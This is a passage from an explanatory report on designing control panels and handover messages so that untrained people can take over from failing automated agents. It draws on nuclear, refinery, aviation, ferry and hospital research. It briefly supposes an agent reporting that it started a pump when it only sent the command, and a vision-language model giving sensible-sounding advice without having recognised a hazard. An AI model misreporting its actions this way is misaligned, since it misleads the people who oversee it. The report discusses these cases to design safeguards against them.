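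The agent can also request a handover, which adds a penalty *a*. The transfer is then certain if the human takes over too. Requesting a handover is better than an uncertain override when (1 − *p*)*D* is greater than *a*. The handover should also reduce losses by more than its total penalty, *h + a*, but the published theorem does not always ensure this. With *h* = 10, *a* = 1, *p* = 0.5 and *D* = 5, the theorem prescribes a handover with a penalty of 11 units that reduces losses by only 5.

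The meaning of *p* also differs between two papers by the same researchers. *Principled Authority Switching* uses it for how inclined the human is to override the agent, which may depend on trust or workload. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) defines it as the probability that an attempted override succeeds, given delays and system design. A designer would handle the two problems differently, perhaps giving a reluctant guard a clearer alarm but repairing a button that works only some of the time.

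In a test on controlling a quadrotor's altitude, switching between human and agent led to lower penalties than leaving either in control throughout. The researchers have not yet calibrated *p* to the behaviour of real operators. The model also assumes that the penalties are known, which is doubtful during a failure. For example, the agent in the guard's building might use data from the same faulty sensor that caused the trouble and calculate that everything is fine.

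For the guard, fixed triggers are therefore safer than a continuous calculation of who should have control. The formula still helps explain why a simple takeover button is valuable. If the button always works, *p* is 1. If it starts the thermostat program, so that the guard doesn't have to run the chillers, taking over requires less effort and the expected loss while the guard is in control is lower.

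## Showing the state of the plant or vehicle

A takeover button is useful only to someone who can tell that the plant needs someone to take over. The guard has to learn that from the panel, and even trained operators with many instruments in front of them have missed it.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, then stuck open. A control-room light indicated that the valve was closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close it. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, the plant had installed this light after the valve stuck open a year earlier.

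Cooling water kept pouring out through the valve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains that no instrument showed how much water covered the reactor core. The staff relied on the water level in another vessel, the pressurizer, and assumed that the core was covered as long as that level was high. The pressurizer level stayed high while the core lost its water, and part of the core melted.

The operators also had no single gauge for how close the water was to boiling, which depends on both temperature and pressure. Water boils at roughly 345°C at a typical operating pressure of about 155 bar, but at about 286°C at 70 bar, so water at 290°C turns to steam if the pressure falls to 70 bar. The President's Commission found that the operators knew this concept in general but had never had specific training on its dangers, and they did not recognise what was happening.

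### Milford Haven and alarm floods

At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, operators faced 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds, in the 11 minutes before an explosion on July 24, 1994. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a shut valve that the control system showed as open. The screens gave no overview of the process, and the staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

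A single failure can set off hundreds of alarms because each sensor has its own threshold. If the main pump in the guard's building stops, the panel might show an alarm for the pump, then alarms for low flow, low pressure, a stopped chiller and warm air on every floor. If the list puts the newest alarm at the top, the later alarms soon push the pump alarm off the screen, even though the pump failure explains all of them.

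*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, defines an *alarm flood* as starting when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. It also collects limits from EEMUA 191, a British industry guide first published in 1999, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. Each operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and no more than ten in any ten minutes during an upset. The system should be in flood less than 1% of the time. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

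Many plants have missed these targets. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) reports that about a third of 37 operator consoles met the limit for normal operation. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso plant where operators ordinarily dealt with at least 300 or 400 alarms a day, while the steady-state limit allows roughly 144. Investigators once counted 8,500 alarms there in a 12-hour shift.

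Experiments on a simulated pipeline give the upper limit some support. Control Global's *How to Build a Better Operator* reports that university students performed equally well at one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, but alarms began to queue up at 20. In later hour-long runs with a smaller share of high-priority alarms, the queue did not become serious until 30. The number a person can handle therefore probably depends on how many are urgent.

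*Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010) found that people responded faster when the display grouped alarms by category instead of listing them by time. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* reports an improvement of about 40% for students at the higher alarm rate when alarms were grouped by priority. It adds that professional operators often say they prefer the list ordered by time, so asking users which display they like is a poor substitute for testing it.

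The published limits apply to trained operators in central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises smaller plants to adjust them. The guide allows ten minutes per alarm because an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. The guard would need longer. A sensible panel for the guard's desk would sound only when the guard has to act, and send every other alarm to the building engineer.

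### Designing a display around the plant's physics

Limiting alarms reduces the noise, but it doesn't help anyone understand a fault that the designers never expected. *Ecological interface design*, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, addresses this by starting from the plant's purpose and physical laws. ("Ecological" refers to the relationship between people and their working environment.)

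The designer first describes the plant at five levels, known as an *abstraction hierarchy*. For the guard's building it might look like this:

| Level | Cooling plant |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the servers below 36°C |
| Balances and limits | Heat entering the server room against heat leaving it |
| Processes | Chilling water, pumping it, blowing air across cold pipes |
| Equipment | Two chillers, their pumps, valves and fans |
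| Physical form | Where each machine stands and what it looks like |

Each level gives the reason for the one below it. A pump runs to move chilled water, which carries heat out of the room and keeps the servers below their temperature limit. Someone who notices a problem at the top level can work down to find the machine causing it.

The designer then works out what must be measured in the plant at each level. Conventional control screens are mostly *mimic displays*, diagrams of pipes, pumps and valves with numbers beside them. They show the equipment well but often leave operators to work out the balances in their heads. An ecological display shows these relationships graphically.

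A heat balance is a simple example. Suppose the servers give off 60 kilowatts and the cooling removes 45. The remaining 15 kilowatts warm the room at a rate of

**(heat in − heat out) / C**

where *C* is the heat needed to warm the room and its contents by 1°C. If *C* is 1 kilowatt-hour, the temperature rises by 15°C an hour, or 1°C every four minutes. With no cooling at all, it would rise by 1°C a minute, as in the earlier example of the overheating server room.

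A mimic display would show the water flow and the temperatures of the water entering and leaving the room. To find the heat removed, an operator would have to multiply the flow by the temperature difference and by the heat capacity of water. For instance, water that flows at 1.8 litres a second and leaves 6°C warmer than it entered carries away about 45 kilowatts. An ecological display could draw the heat removed as a bar beside a longer bar for the 60 kilowatts the servers produce. The size of the gap between the bars would show how fast the room is warming.

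The balance also helps people notice faults that have no alarm. If the two bars are equal but the room keeps getting warmer, either a sensor is wrong or heat is coming from somewhere else, perhaps through a propped-open door to a hot plant room. The designer doesn't have to anticipate the open door, because conservation of energy applies whatever the cause.

### Trials with professional operators

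Ecological displays have done fairly well in tests with professionals, but the benefits are narrower than the theory predicts. In *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, Jamieson (2007) had professional operators detect, diagnose and respond to faults in an industrial simulator. One group used the plant's current displays, a second used an ecological display based only on the plant's physical structure, and a third used an ecological display that also included task information. Both ecological groups finished sooner and took fewer control actions than the first group. Only the display with task information also improved diagnosis and overall performance scores.

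*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports a more mixed result from a trial in a nuclear plant simulator in Halden, Norway. Six licensed crews took part, all from a plant identical to the simulated one. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, but the results concern only the turbine operators, who used three kinds of display: a computer version of the plant's old wall panels, an improved version with some trend graphs, and an ecological display.

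The crews trained for six hours on the first day and another hour on the second, then worked through six scenarios. Plant procedures covered the faults in only three of them. Lau and colleagues divided each scenario into the minutes before the first alarm, when operators could catch the problem early, and the 30 to 40 minutes afterwards, when they had to deal with it. An expert awarded points for actions that specialists had defined in advance.

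The type of display had no significant effect overall (p = 0.41). The ecological display had a marked advantage only before the first alarm, and only for faults that the procedures did not cover. It gave no clear advantage once operators had to fix those faults, although the theory predicted one. The interaction between display, type of fault and phase was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variation in scores, after correcting for workload.

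A display of balances should be good for detecting unexpected faults early, which is valuable. But the finding comes from six turbine operators, and the expert who scored them watched them work and so probably knew which display they were using. The finding needs a larger trial before anyone treats it as settled.

Control rooms also use *overview displays*, which show the state of a whole plant on one large screen. *Measuring Nuclear Control Room Operators' Performance in the Context of Overview Displays* (Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald, 2024) reports two studies that tested 25 licensed operators. The operators used the overview, their workstation screens or both to answer up to 30 quick questions about the plant, such as what the total flow of a water supply was.

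In the study with 12 operators, the overview matched the style of the workstation screens. Operators answered 90% of questions correctly and took about 9 seconds per question. In the study with 13 operators, the overview consisted of eight tiles with different colour codes. Operators answered 86% correctly and took about 15 seconds per question. Neither study found a significant difference in accuracy or speed between having the overview, the workstation screens or both.

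Fernandes and colleagues see a trend in favour of consistent design, partly because accuracy in the study with the mismatched overview was lowest when operators had both kinds of screen. The evidence for this trend is weak, because some operators in that study came from a different type of reactor and took about twice as long to answer as the others, which could explain much of the gap between the two studies. The experimenters also opened all the necessary screens in advance and told the operators not to change them. Operators therefore didn't have to search through menus, which is the work an overview is supposed to save, so the null result is little evidence about whether an overview would help someone who doesn't know which menu to open.

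The design of an overview display can still affect how well operators perform. *Evaluating Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-based Design for Control Room Operator Level 1* (Vargas, 2015) tested three overview displays with 48 experienced operators. They performed best overall with one called Calm Water, which shows no marker for a normal reading. When a reading drifts, a coloured tag appears, and its distance from the centre line shows how far the reading has moved. Operators responded more slowly and reported a higher workload with a more elaborate display that used different shapes for different gauges, though it had some benefit for their awareness of the plant's condition.

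### What carries over to the guard

Nearly everyone in the display trials was a professional who had trained on the new screens beforehand. The pipeline experiments come closest to comparing professionals with novices. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that professionals repeated part of the simulation that the students had used. The two groups performed about the same at 10 alarms in ten minutes, but the professionals were about twice as fast at 20. Experience seems to matter more as the load rises, so keeping the number of alarms low should help a newcomer more than an expert. However, the students were studying engineering and construction management and knew the experiment was about alarms, advantages the guard doesn't have.

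The Halden result is also limited evidence that an ecological display would help the guard. The display helped operators notice trouble before any alarm sounded, but it made no clear difference in the later phase, even for licensed operators. The guard arrives after the alarm and faces a task more like that later phase.

A graph of heat flows might also mean nothing to someone who has never thought of cooling as a balance between heat entering and heat leaving. Jamieson's trial suggests a solution, because operators diagnosed faults better only when the display combined the plant's physics with information about their task. A designer can use the abstraction hierarchy to decide what to calculate, then show the guard only the result that matters for the next decision. The graph can go on a second screen for the building engineer.

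### A first screen for the cooling plant

Suppose it is 3:08 a.m. The agent has stopped, one chiller is still running, and the server room is at 27°C and warming by 1°C every four minutes. The guard's first screen could have five lines:

| Line | What the guard reads |
|---|---|
| Condition and limit | Server room 27°C and rising. Limit 36°C. |
| Time left | Start backup cooling now. After 3:41 a.m. it will be too late. |
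| Working | Chiller 2 is cooling the servers, but not enough. |
| Failed | Automatic control has stopped. |
| Unknown | Chilled-water temperature. The sensor is faulty. |

Below them, the screen would name who has control and show the button for basic cooling.

The limit has to appear beside the temperature because the guard cannot know whether 27°C is dangerous. A simple bar could show how far the temperature is from the limit, much as Calm Water shows how far a reading has drifted. Vargas tested complete displays, so this feature alone may not explain why operators did well with Calm Water.

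Display research offers less support for showing the time left, which depends mainly on arithmetic. At the current rate, the room will reach 36°C in 36 minutes, at 3:44 a.m. The backup chiller takes three minutes to take effect, so the guard must start it by 3:41. The word "now" matters because drivers in the takeover experiments who had extra time used much of it before acting, and a deadline alone might encourage the guard to wait. If chiller 2 also stopped, the 36 minutes would shrink to nine, so the panel must keep recalculating and sound again if the deadline becomes much earlier.

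The line about chiller 2 keeps the guard from assuming that all cooling has failed. The accident at Three Mile Island shows why this line should be based on a measured effect. The panel could check that the air leaving the server room's cooling unit is colder than the air entering it. A running signal from the chiller would not be enough, because its pump might have stopped.

One line should describe the failure by naming its earliest known cause, without listing the consequences. The operators at Milford Haven had 275 messages and no overview, and a guard would be no better off with a list of every warm room. If the panel can't identify the cause, it should report the most important thing that has stopped and list the cause under "unknown".

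The last line is the easiest to leave out and the hardest for the guard to use. It is mainly there to stop people from trusting a substitute reading, as the staff at Three Mile Island did with the pressurizer level. A panel that keeps showing the last good reading from a broken sensor can lead to the same mistake. The guard can also read this line over the phone to the engineer, who will then know which other readings to distrust.

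Colours need the same care as words. The designers of the tiled overview were asked to use the plant's own codes for red and green, which conflicted with those on the simulator's workstations. In some power plants, red marks a running pump. A firefighter would probably read red as a fault, so the guard's screen should show "running" or "stopped" next to any colour.

The five lines also suit a driverless car that has stopped at an accident. A firefighter needs to know whether the brakes are holding. The car should check this at the brakes and wheels rather than rely on the command it sent them. "Unknown" could include whether anyone is under the vehicle, as someone was in the Cruise crash.

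### Readings that do not pass through the agent

The guard needs the screen most when the agent has failed, so it is risky to let the agent fill it in, even though that would be the simplest design because the agent already collects every reading. If the agent crashes, the screen may freeze on a normal-looking temperature from 20 minutes ago. If the agent has misunderstood the plant, the screen will show the same mistake to the guard, the one person who could notice it. An agent may also report that it has started a pump when it has only sent the command, which would repeat the problem with the light at Three Mile Island.

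The sensors should feed the panel directly, through wiring and a small fixed program that keep working without the agent. The program needs only simple rules to compare the temperature with its limit, calculate from the recent rise how long it will take to reach that limit, and mark a reading as unknown when it is old or physically impossible. Each reading should show its age so that the person taking over can see when it has stopped updating.

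Like the fallback thermostat, the panel should not rely on a single sensor. If the server room's two thermometers disagree, the panel should show that they do. Until someone resolves the disagreement, it can calculate the deadline from the higher reading or the faster rise. The guard may then act earlier than necessary but is unlikely to act too late. The program would not need the broken chilled-water sensor for this, because the thermometers show how fast the room is warming.

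An agent might well be better than a few fixed rules at working out which sensor has failed, or why many alarms have gone off at once. If the agent is still running, the panel can show its diagnosis beside the measurements, but separate from them and labelled as opinion. The guard can then see if the agent reports that all is well while both thermometers show the temperature rising.

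## Showing what the agent is doing and what it will do next

While the agent is running, the guard needs to know its plans as well as the state of the plant. Two thermometers can show that the server room is getting warmer, but not that the agent is about to start a pump. Suppose that at 3:08 a.m. the agent is working normally and the guard finds water under chiller 1, which is off. It looks safe to kneel and push a bucket under the leak. Four minutes later the agent starts the chiller, and its pump forces water out of the split hose into the guard's face.

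*Transparency* is the extent to which a display shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Showing more can do harm, because every extra line takes time to read and a convincing explanation can lead people to accept a bad decision.

### Three levels of transparency

The framework that dominates this research comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, took the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and foreseeing) and worked out what a display should show about an agent to support each one. For the guard's panel, the levels might look like this:

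| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and proposed actions | Automatic control is on and is about to start chiller 1. |
| 2 | Its reasons and the limits it works within | Chiller 2 alone cannot remove enough heat. |
| 3 | The outcome it expects, and how uncertain that is | With both chillers on, the server room should stay between 24 and 27°C. |

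The last line gives a range because people often misread numerical probabilities, and Chen and colleagues suggest ranges as an alternative. The guard can also compare a range with the thermometer reading.

In the theory of situation awareness, each level builds on the one before, but a display can skip a level. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an urgent situation, showing the proposed action and its expected outcome may be enough. They also warn that more information means more work for the reader. They don't expect transparency to always increase trust, since a clear view of an unreliable agent should make people trust it less.

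Researchers disagree about how well experiments support the framework. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, reported that people's performance consistently improved across their studies as agents became more transparent. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) found that performance did not always rise from level to level, that effects on workload were mostly weak, and that effects on situation awareness were small or absent. Designers had also assigned the same kind of information to different levels, so the experiments did not all test the same thing. The levels are a useful checklist, but designers can't assume that adding another level will help.

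### Three experiments in a nuclear simulator

Most early tests of transparency used military decision aids. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) tested it with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator.

The first two experiments concerned automation inside individual parts of the plant, including controllers, protections, automatic programs and *interlocks*, which block an action until certain conditions are met. Such devices often work out of sight, so an operator may not know why a pump won't start. Crews benefited when the displays made this automation visible, which supported the design principle.

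The chillers' five-minute protective timer is a device of this kind. Without an explanation, the guard may think the chiller is broken or keep pressing the button. The message "Chiller 1 can restart in 4 minutes" would prevent both mistakes, and the two experiments give some support for including it.

In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out the plant's procedures and dedicated displays showed what it was doing, but the benefits seen earlier did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson think the kind of automation matters. They conclude that transparency helps with local components, but that designers should be cautious about assuming it helps with agents.

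Several explanations fit this result. An interlock has one or two conditions to show, while an agent working through a procedure produces a stream of steps, and following them can become a separate task. Skraaning and colleagues mention a 2009 simulator experiment in which transparency overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks. Crews may also have had to look away from the plant's own readings to consult the agent's displays. The third experiment differed from the others in both the automation and how the displays presented it, so its results don't show which difference mattered. They also don't prove that agent displays are useless, but the guard's agent is more like the procedure agent than an interlock.

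Hiding automation can be far worse. Skraaning and colleagues discuss two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In both crashes the sensor was wrong. The crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the aircraft did not mention the software, and nothing in the cockpit showed that it was active, so the pilots had to counteract a system they could not identify.

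Electronic stability control in cars also corrects skids silently, and it saves thousands of lives a year. Drivers rarely need to oppose it, so they lose little by not seeing it work. A display should therefore prioritize automation that someone may have to stop or oppose.

### Faster decisions, but missed errors

Transparency did better in experiments with decision aids than in the third nuclear experiment. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which covered both normal operation and automation failures. Transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. It also improved situation awareness, but it made people depend more on the automation, which is dangerous when the automation is wrong.

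Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues examined this danger in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023). They had 193 novices choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 simulated missions, with advice from a computer. The advice was correct on 90% of missions for half the participants and on 65% for the rest. One version of the display compared the computer's scores for the two vehicles. A more transparent version also showed how the computer calculated each score, including which hazards it took into account.

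With the more transparent display, people took an average of 13.5 seconds to make a correct decision, compared with 18.0 seconds with the less transparent one, and reported a slightly lower workload. When a recommendation was correct, they both accepted it and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate in 94% of cases, compared with 88% with the less transparent display.

However, participants with the more transparent display were no better at catching wrong recommendations. When the computer was usually right, they rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 67% for participants with the other display. They accepted the remaining third or so even though their display contained the evidence against them. People who used the more transparent display with the less reliable computer rejected 76%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people check less carefully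 when automation has a good record, and a building owner would want to buy an agent with such a record.

Other experiments had similar results. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), greater transparency led people to check the automation less and did not make their decisions more accurate. Reminding people to be careful doesn't seem to help. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, telling participants to take their time and check the display whenever their trust was inappropriate did not improve accuracy. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, found that people used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds to decide instead of 25.

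An agent could also state how confident it is. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a trial in which 67 of the 131 students saw whether a computer was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice. When the computer was only somewhat confident, students who saw the labels rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice, and the labels brought no overall gain. Pharmer and colleagues likewise found no benefit from confidence estimates in a simulated ship-collision task. Performance did improve in a separate experiment, in which they explained beforehand which features of the situation the aid used. A few minutes of explanation when a guard starts the job may therefore help more than a confidence percentage on the screen during an alarm.

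The findings on workload are inconsistent. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 US Army aviators performed several tasks at once while an automated system sometimes took over part of the work. Displays that showed the system's state and reasons increased the aviators' workload. The aviators also understood and anticipated the situation better with the plainer displays.

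The difference may come from what else people had to do. In the vehicle task, reading the display was the whole job, and the more transparent version did some of the arithmetic for them. The aviators had to read the explanations while doing other things. A guard with an alarm sounding and the engineer on the phone is more like the aviators. The guard has also had no practice with the display, whereas even the novices in Gegoff's experiment watched 40 minutes of training videos and completed 20 practice missions.

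### Movement that reveals its goal

A machine's movement can show people what it will do next. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable from legible movement. *Predictable* movement is what people expect when they already know the robot's goal, which usually means the most efficient path. *Legible* movement lets people work out the goal early, before the robot gets there.

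Suppose a laboratory robot could be reaching for either of two flasks. The model assumes that an observer expects efficient movement, so a goal becomes less likely if the path so far would be a detour on the way to it. For each possible goal *G*:

**P(*G* | path so far) ∝ P(*G*) × exp(−*d*)**

Here P(*G*) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved. The detour *d* is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of getting from there to *G*, minus the lowest cost of going from the start to *G*. To score a whole movement, the researchers average the probability of the true goal over time and give the early moments more weight:

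**legibility = Σ *f(t)* P(true goal | path up to *t*) / Σ *f(t)***

where the weight *f(t)* falls as the movement proceeds.

For example, suppose both flasks are 40 cm in front of the gripper, one 30 cm to the left and the other 30 cm to the right. Each 10 cm of movement has a cost of 1, and the flasks are equally likely goals at first. If the gripper heads straight for the right-hand flask, the observer is 69% sure of the goal after 10 cm. If it first moves 10 cm directly to the right, the observer is 77% sure by then, but the whole path is about 55 cm long instead of 50.

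Ships' crews follow a similar principle. The international collision regulations require a ship that is avoiding another to change course by enough for the other crew to notice, if circumstances allow. Several small turns would leave the other crew unsure what the ship was doing, even though they might avoid the collision just as well.

Legible movement has limits for newcomers. The model assumes that the observer knows the possible goals, and a firefighter may not know that a stationary car could try to pull over. A detour also needs space, and an exaggerated one can look like a fault. Chillers and valves have no path to exaggerate, so an agent running a cooling plant has to signal its next action another way, such as with a warning tone and a message before a fan starts.

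### A ferry that steers away from a diver's flag

In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that acts between an alert and a human takeover. They used a 5-metre prototype ferry in a Norwegian harbour. Conventional collision avoidance can detect a buoy but may not recognise that its flag means divers are in the water. The researchers therefore gave a camera image, marked with numbered paths across open water, to a *vision-language model*, an AI model that interprets pictures and writes text. The model chose one of the paths or told the boat to stay where it was.

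On 40 harbour scenes, the best model chose a path that human raters found acceptable 68% of the time. Always staying put was acceptable in 45% of the scenes, and always taking the rightmost path in 50%. Models were better at describing the scenes, with a top score of 0.87 out of 1, so a good description did not guarantee a good path. Some descriptions also recommended sensible-sounding precautions, such as slowing down, when the model had not recognised the hazard, so an operator reading only the recommendation could easily overestimate what the model had recognised.

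Five people then took over the real boat from a control room on shore. Three of them had never driven a boat, and none had driven one remotely. After a short practice drive, the researchers asked each person to imagine being the captain in charge of ten ferries. The researchers triggered the alert by hand, and the model took about 30 seconds to respond. Once the boat had begun its manoeuvre, the participant came to the controls without having been told about the diver's flag. They had to work out what was happening, take over with a joystick and bring the boat to the nearest dock.

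The upper screen showed the camera view, an alert banner and the model's account of what it detected, why it mattered and what to do. The lower screen showed a map of the boat's position, its past and predicted path, and the hazard area. The display therefore covered all three levels of transparency.

All five participants at least partly identified the problem, took over and docked safely. But several did not fully understand whether the boat was acting or only suggesting an action, or when it was trying to steer away from the flag. They found the text too long to read at that moment. Those watching the camera often missed the predicted path on the map, and participants asked to see it in the camera view instead. They also wanted the system to keep tracking the hazard so it would not seem to disappear.

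The wording may have added to the confusion about who was acting. In one run, the line describing the action read "Proceed mid-channel left of buoy, slow speed, maintain lookout for divers." A reader could take this as a report of what the boat is doing or as an order to follow. "The boat is steering itself left of the buoy" would be clearer.

The joystick could cause a similar misunderstanding. According to the control equations that Christensen and colleagues published, the automation gradually regains control after the operator has left the joystick alone for a set time. Someone who lets go to read the map might expect the boat to drift. The rules for transferring control are meant to prevent this silent re-engagement.

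All five participants succeeded, but five people are too few to estimate reliably how often others would fail. Even if 45% of similar people would fail, a group of five would all succeed about 1 time in 20. The participants also came from within the organisation, had practised with the joystick and faced only one scenario. Nobody used a different display for comparison, so the trial can't show that the explanations helped. A small trial is better at revealing problems. If a third of users misunderstand who is steering, there is an 87% chance that at least one in a group of five will do so. Designers should therefore act on the confusion about control, although the trial can't establish how common it is.

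### What the agent will do if nobody acts

For a newcomer, the most important fact about the agent's intentions is what will happen if nobody does anything, and when. The guard can't decide whether to wait, call the engineer or press the button without it. The guard kneeling beside chiller 1 needs to read:

**If nobody acts, chiller 1 will start at 3:12 a.m.**

Next, the guard needs to know whether the agent is acting, only making a suggestion, or stopped. The screen should then show the agent's goal in a few words, such as "keeping the servers cool", so that the guard knows what stopping it might put at risk. This order is a judgement from the evidence, and no experiment has tested it on guards. Most of the agent's reasons belong on a second screen for the building engineer, because they take time to read and seem to do little to help people catch the agent's mistakes. A reason belongs on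 the first screen when a normal action would otherwise look like a fault, as with the timer that keeps a chiller off.

The panel's line about 3:12 is useful only if the agent can't change its plan at 3:10. A learned agent may revise its plan whenever a reading changes, and its own account of the plan may be wrong. The authority layer, the small fixed program between the agent and the equipment, can solve part of this problem. It could require the agent to submit each start command four minutes in advance, display that command, and refuse to start anything sooner. The panel would then show a limit that the layer enforces even if the agent's account is wrong. Four minutes would be too long for some equipment, and protective systems must still be able to act immediately, so the panel has to name any machine that may start without notice. Anyone reaching into a machine would still need to lock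 off its supply first.

If the agent has stopped, the layer can show what the fixed fallback will do, such as "If nobody acts, basic cooling will start at 3:38 a.m." If there is no fallback, the panel should make that equally clear: "Nothing will start by itself. The servers will overheat at 3:44 a.m."

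## The handover message

The message "Nothing will start by itself" tells a guard something useful in five words. Someone has to choose the words, their order and the accompanying sound long before the failure. Hospital and control room staff have long experience of handing over to one another, and car researchers have tested what to say to a driver. An AI agent adds a new difficulty because it can write a fluent account of a failure that leaves out the fact the guard most needs.

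### How people hand over to each other

In 1995, a surgical team in Tampa, Florida, amputated the wrong leg of a patient, Willie King. A clerk had entered the wrong leg, and the error was not mentioned when one surgical nurse handed over to another. Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, cite the case as a reason for hospitals to learn from other high-risk work. They drew on 422 hours of observation at NASA's space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto.

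Every handover observed in the research was a face-to-face conversation, usually lasting between one and 15 minutes. The people taking over also asked questions. In 16 shift changes at mission control, they asked 75, eight of them to catch errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?" Patterson, quoted in Ohio State's account of the research, says this helps because the outgoing person may have fixated on one solution, and a new person can break the fixation.

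In all four settings, the newcomers also checked the current state for themselves before or during the conversation. At the nuclear plants, they reviewed the control panels and alarms. The ambulance dispatchers had a map in front of them, so they could skip most vehicle locations and talk about errors in the map or things it could not show, such as a broken stretcher. A handover message for the guard can likewise leave routine readings to the display.

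Everyone could see who was responsible. At the nuclear plants, the newcomer took over the chair. One ambulance dispatcher said it was "almost insulting" to plug in headphones before the previous dispatcher had handed over, because that signaled taking control.

In mission control, the outgoing team also gave its opinion about what to do next, which the observers did not see elsewhere. For instance, a controller who reported a hydraulic leak in a power unit also recommended keeping the unit off during re-entry. The message has to include a recommendation because the guard, unlike someone who knows the system, can't work one out from the facts.

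Patterson and colleagues looked for 21 handover strategies and found 19, but they did not measure whether any of them worked. Everyone they observed was trained for the job they were taking over, and nearly all could question the person leaving it, whereas a guard taking over from a crashed agent has no such training and cannot question the agent.

### The I-PASS trials

Doctors have tested a standard handover more directly. I-PASS is a training programme for hospital doctors, named after the five parts each handover should contain: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. The doctors practise in workshops, and senior colleagues watch their handovers and give feedback.

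The first large trial covered 10,740 admissions to children's wards at nine teaching hospitals in the United States and Canada. Researchers counted errors for six months before the programme and for the same part of the year afterwards. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and cases of preventable harm from 4.7 to 3.3. Handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the nurses collecting the reports had become less thorough. But the trial had no separate control group, and three of the nine hospitals had no significant drop in errors even though their handovers improved.

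Starmer, Spector and colleagues extended the programme to 32 hospitals and several specialties (*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, 2023). Trainee doctors reported 47% fewer cases of harm from poor handovers. This is weaker evidence than the fall in errors in the first trial, because the doctors knew about the programme and reported the harm themselves. Several of the researchers own shares in a company that teaches handover methods, but statisticians with no connection to the company analysed the data.

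Other studies found better handovers but no clear benefit to patients. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) analysed 705 handovers and found lasting improvement in eight of nine elements. Readmissions and the complications they tracked did not change significantly. In a randomised trial at six Argentine intensive care units for children, doctors included more of the required information, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 per 1,000 patient days both with and without the programme. The trial was too small to rule out a reduction in harm of about a quarter.

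A standard structure clearly gets more of the necessary facts into a handover. Its effect on harm is less certain and probably depends on the hospital's other problems. The guard will have had no training in the structure, so the designer has to build it into the message.

### Why read-back exposes misunderstanding

In a *read-back*, the receiver repeats the message to the sender, who can then compare the receiver's version with what they meant. A receiver who only answers "yes" or "understood" may have misunderstood without the sender noticing.

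Suppose the building engineer tells the guard by phone, "Leave chiller 2 running and start basic cooling." The guard says "OK" but thinks chiller 2 is the basic cooling and that no button needs pressing. If the engineer asks, "What are you going to do now?", the guard will answer, "Leave it running," and the engineer can correct the mistake at once. Repeating the instruction word for word would catch a misheard number but not this misunderstanding, whereas a summary in the receiver's own words catches both.

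In the final element of I-PASS, synthesis by the receiver, the person taking over summarises what they heard. The share of observed handovers with a good summary rose from 31% to 83% in the 32 hospitals. The hospitals introduced all the elements together, so nobody knows how much this one contributed. Patterson and colleagues never saw a read-back in their four settings, and they never saw anyone cover the topics in the same order every time. Experts who can question each other for ten minutes may need read-back less than a guard who has never seen the plant does.

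Read-back also needs a sender who can recognise a wrong answer. A crashed agent can't do this, and making the guard answer questions on a panel before it accepts a command would use up time. Read-back works best in the phone call to the engineer, who should ask what the guard is about to press instead of whether everything is clear.

### What to tell a driver

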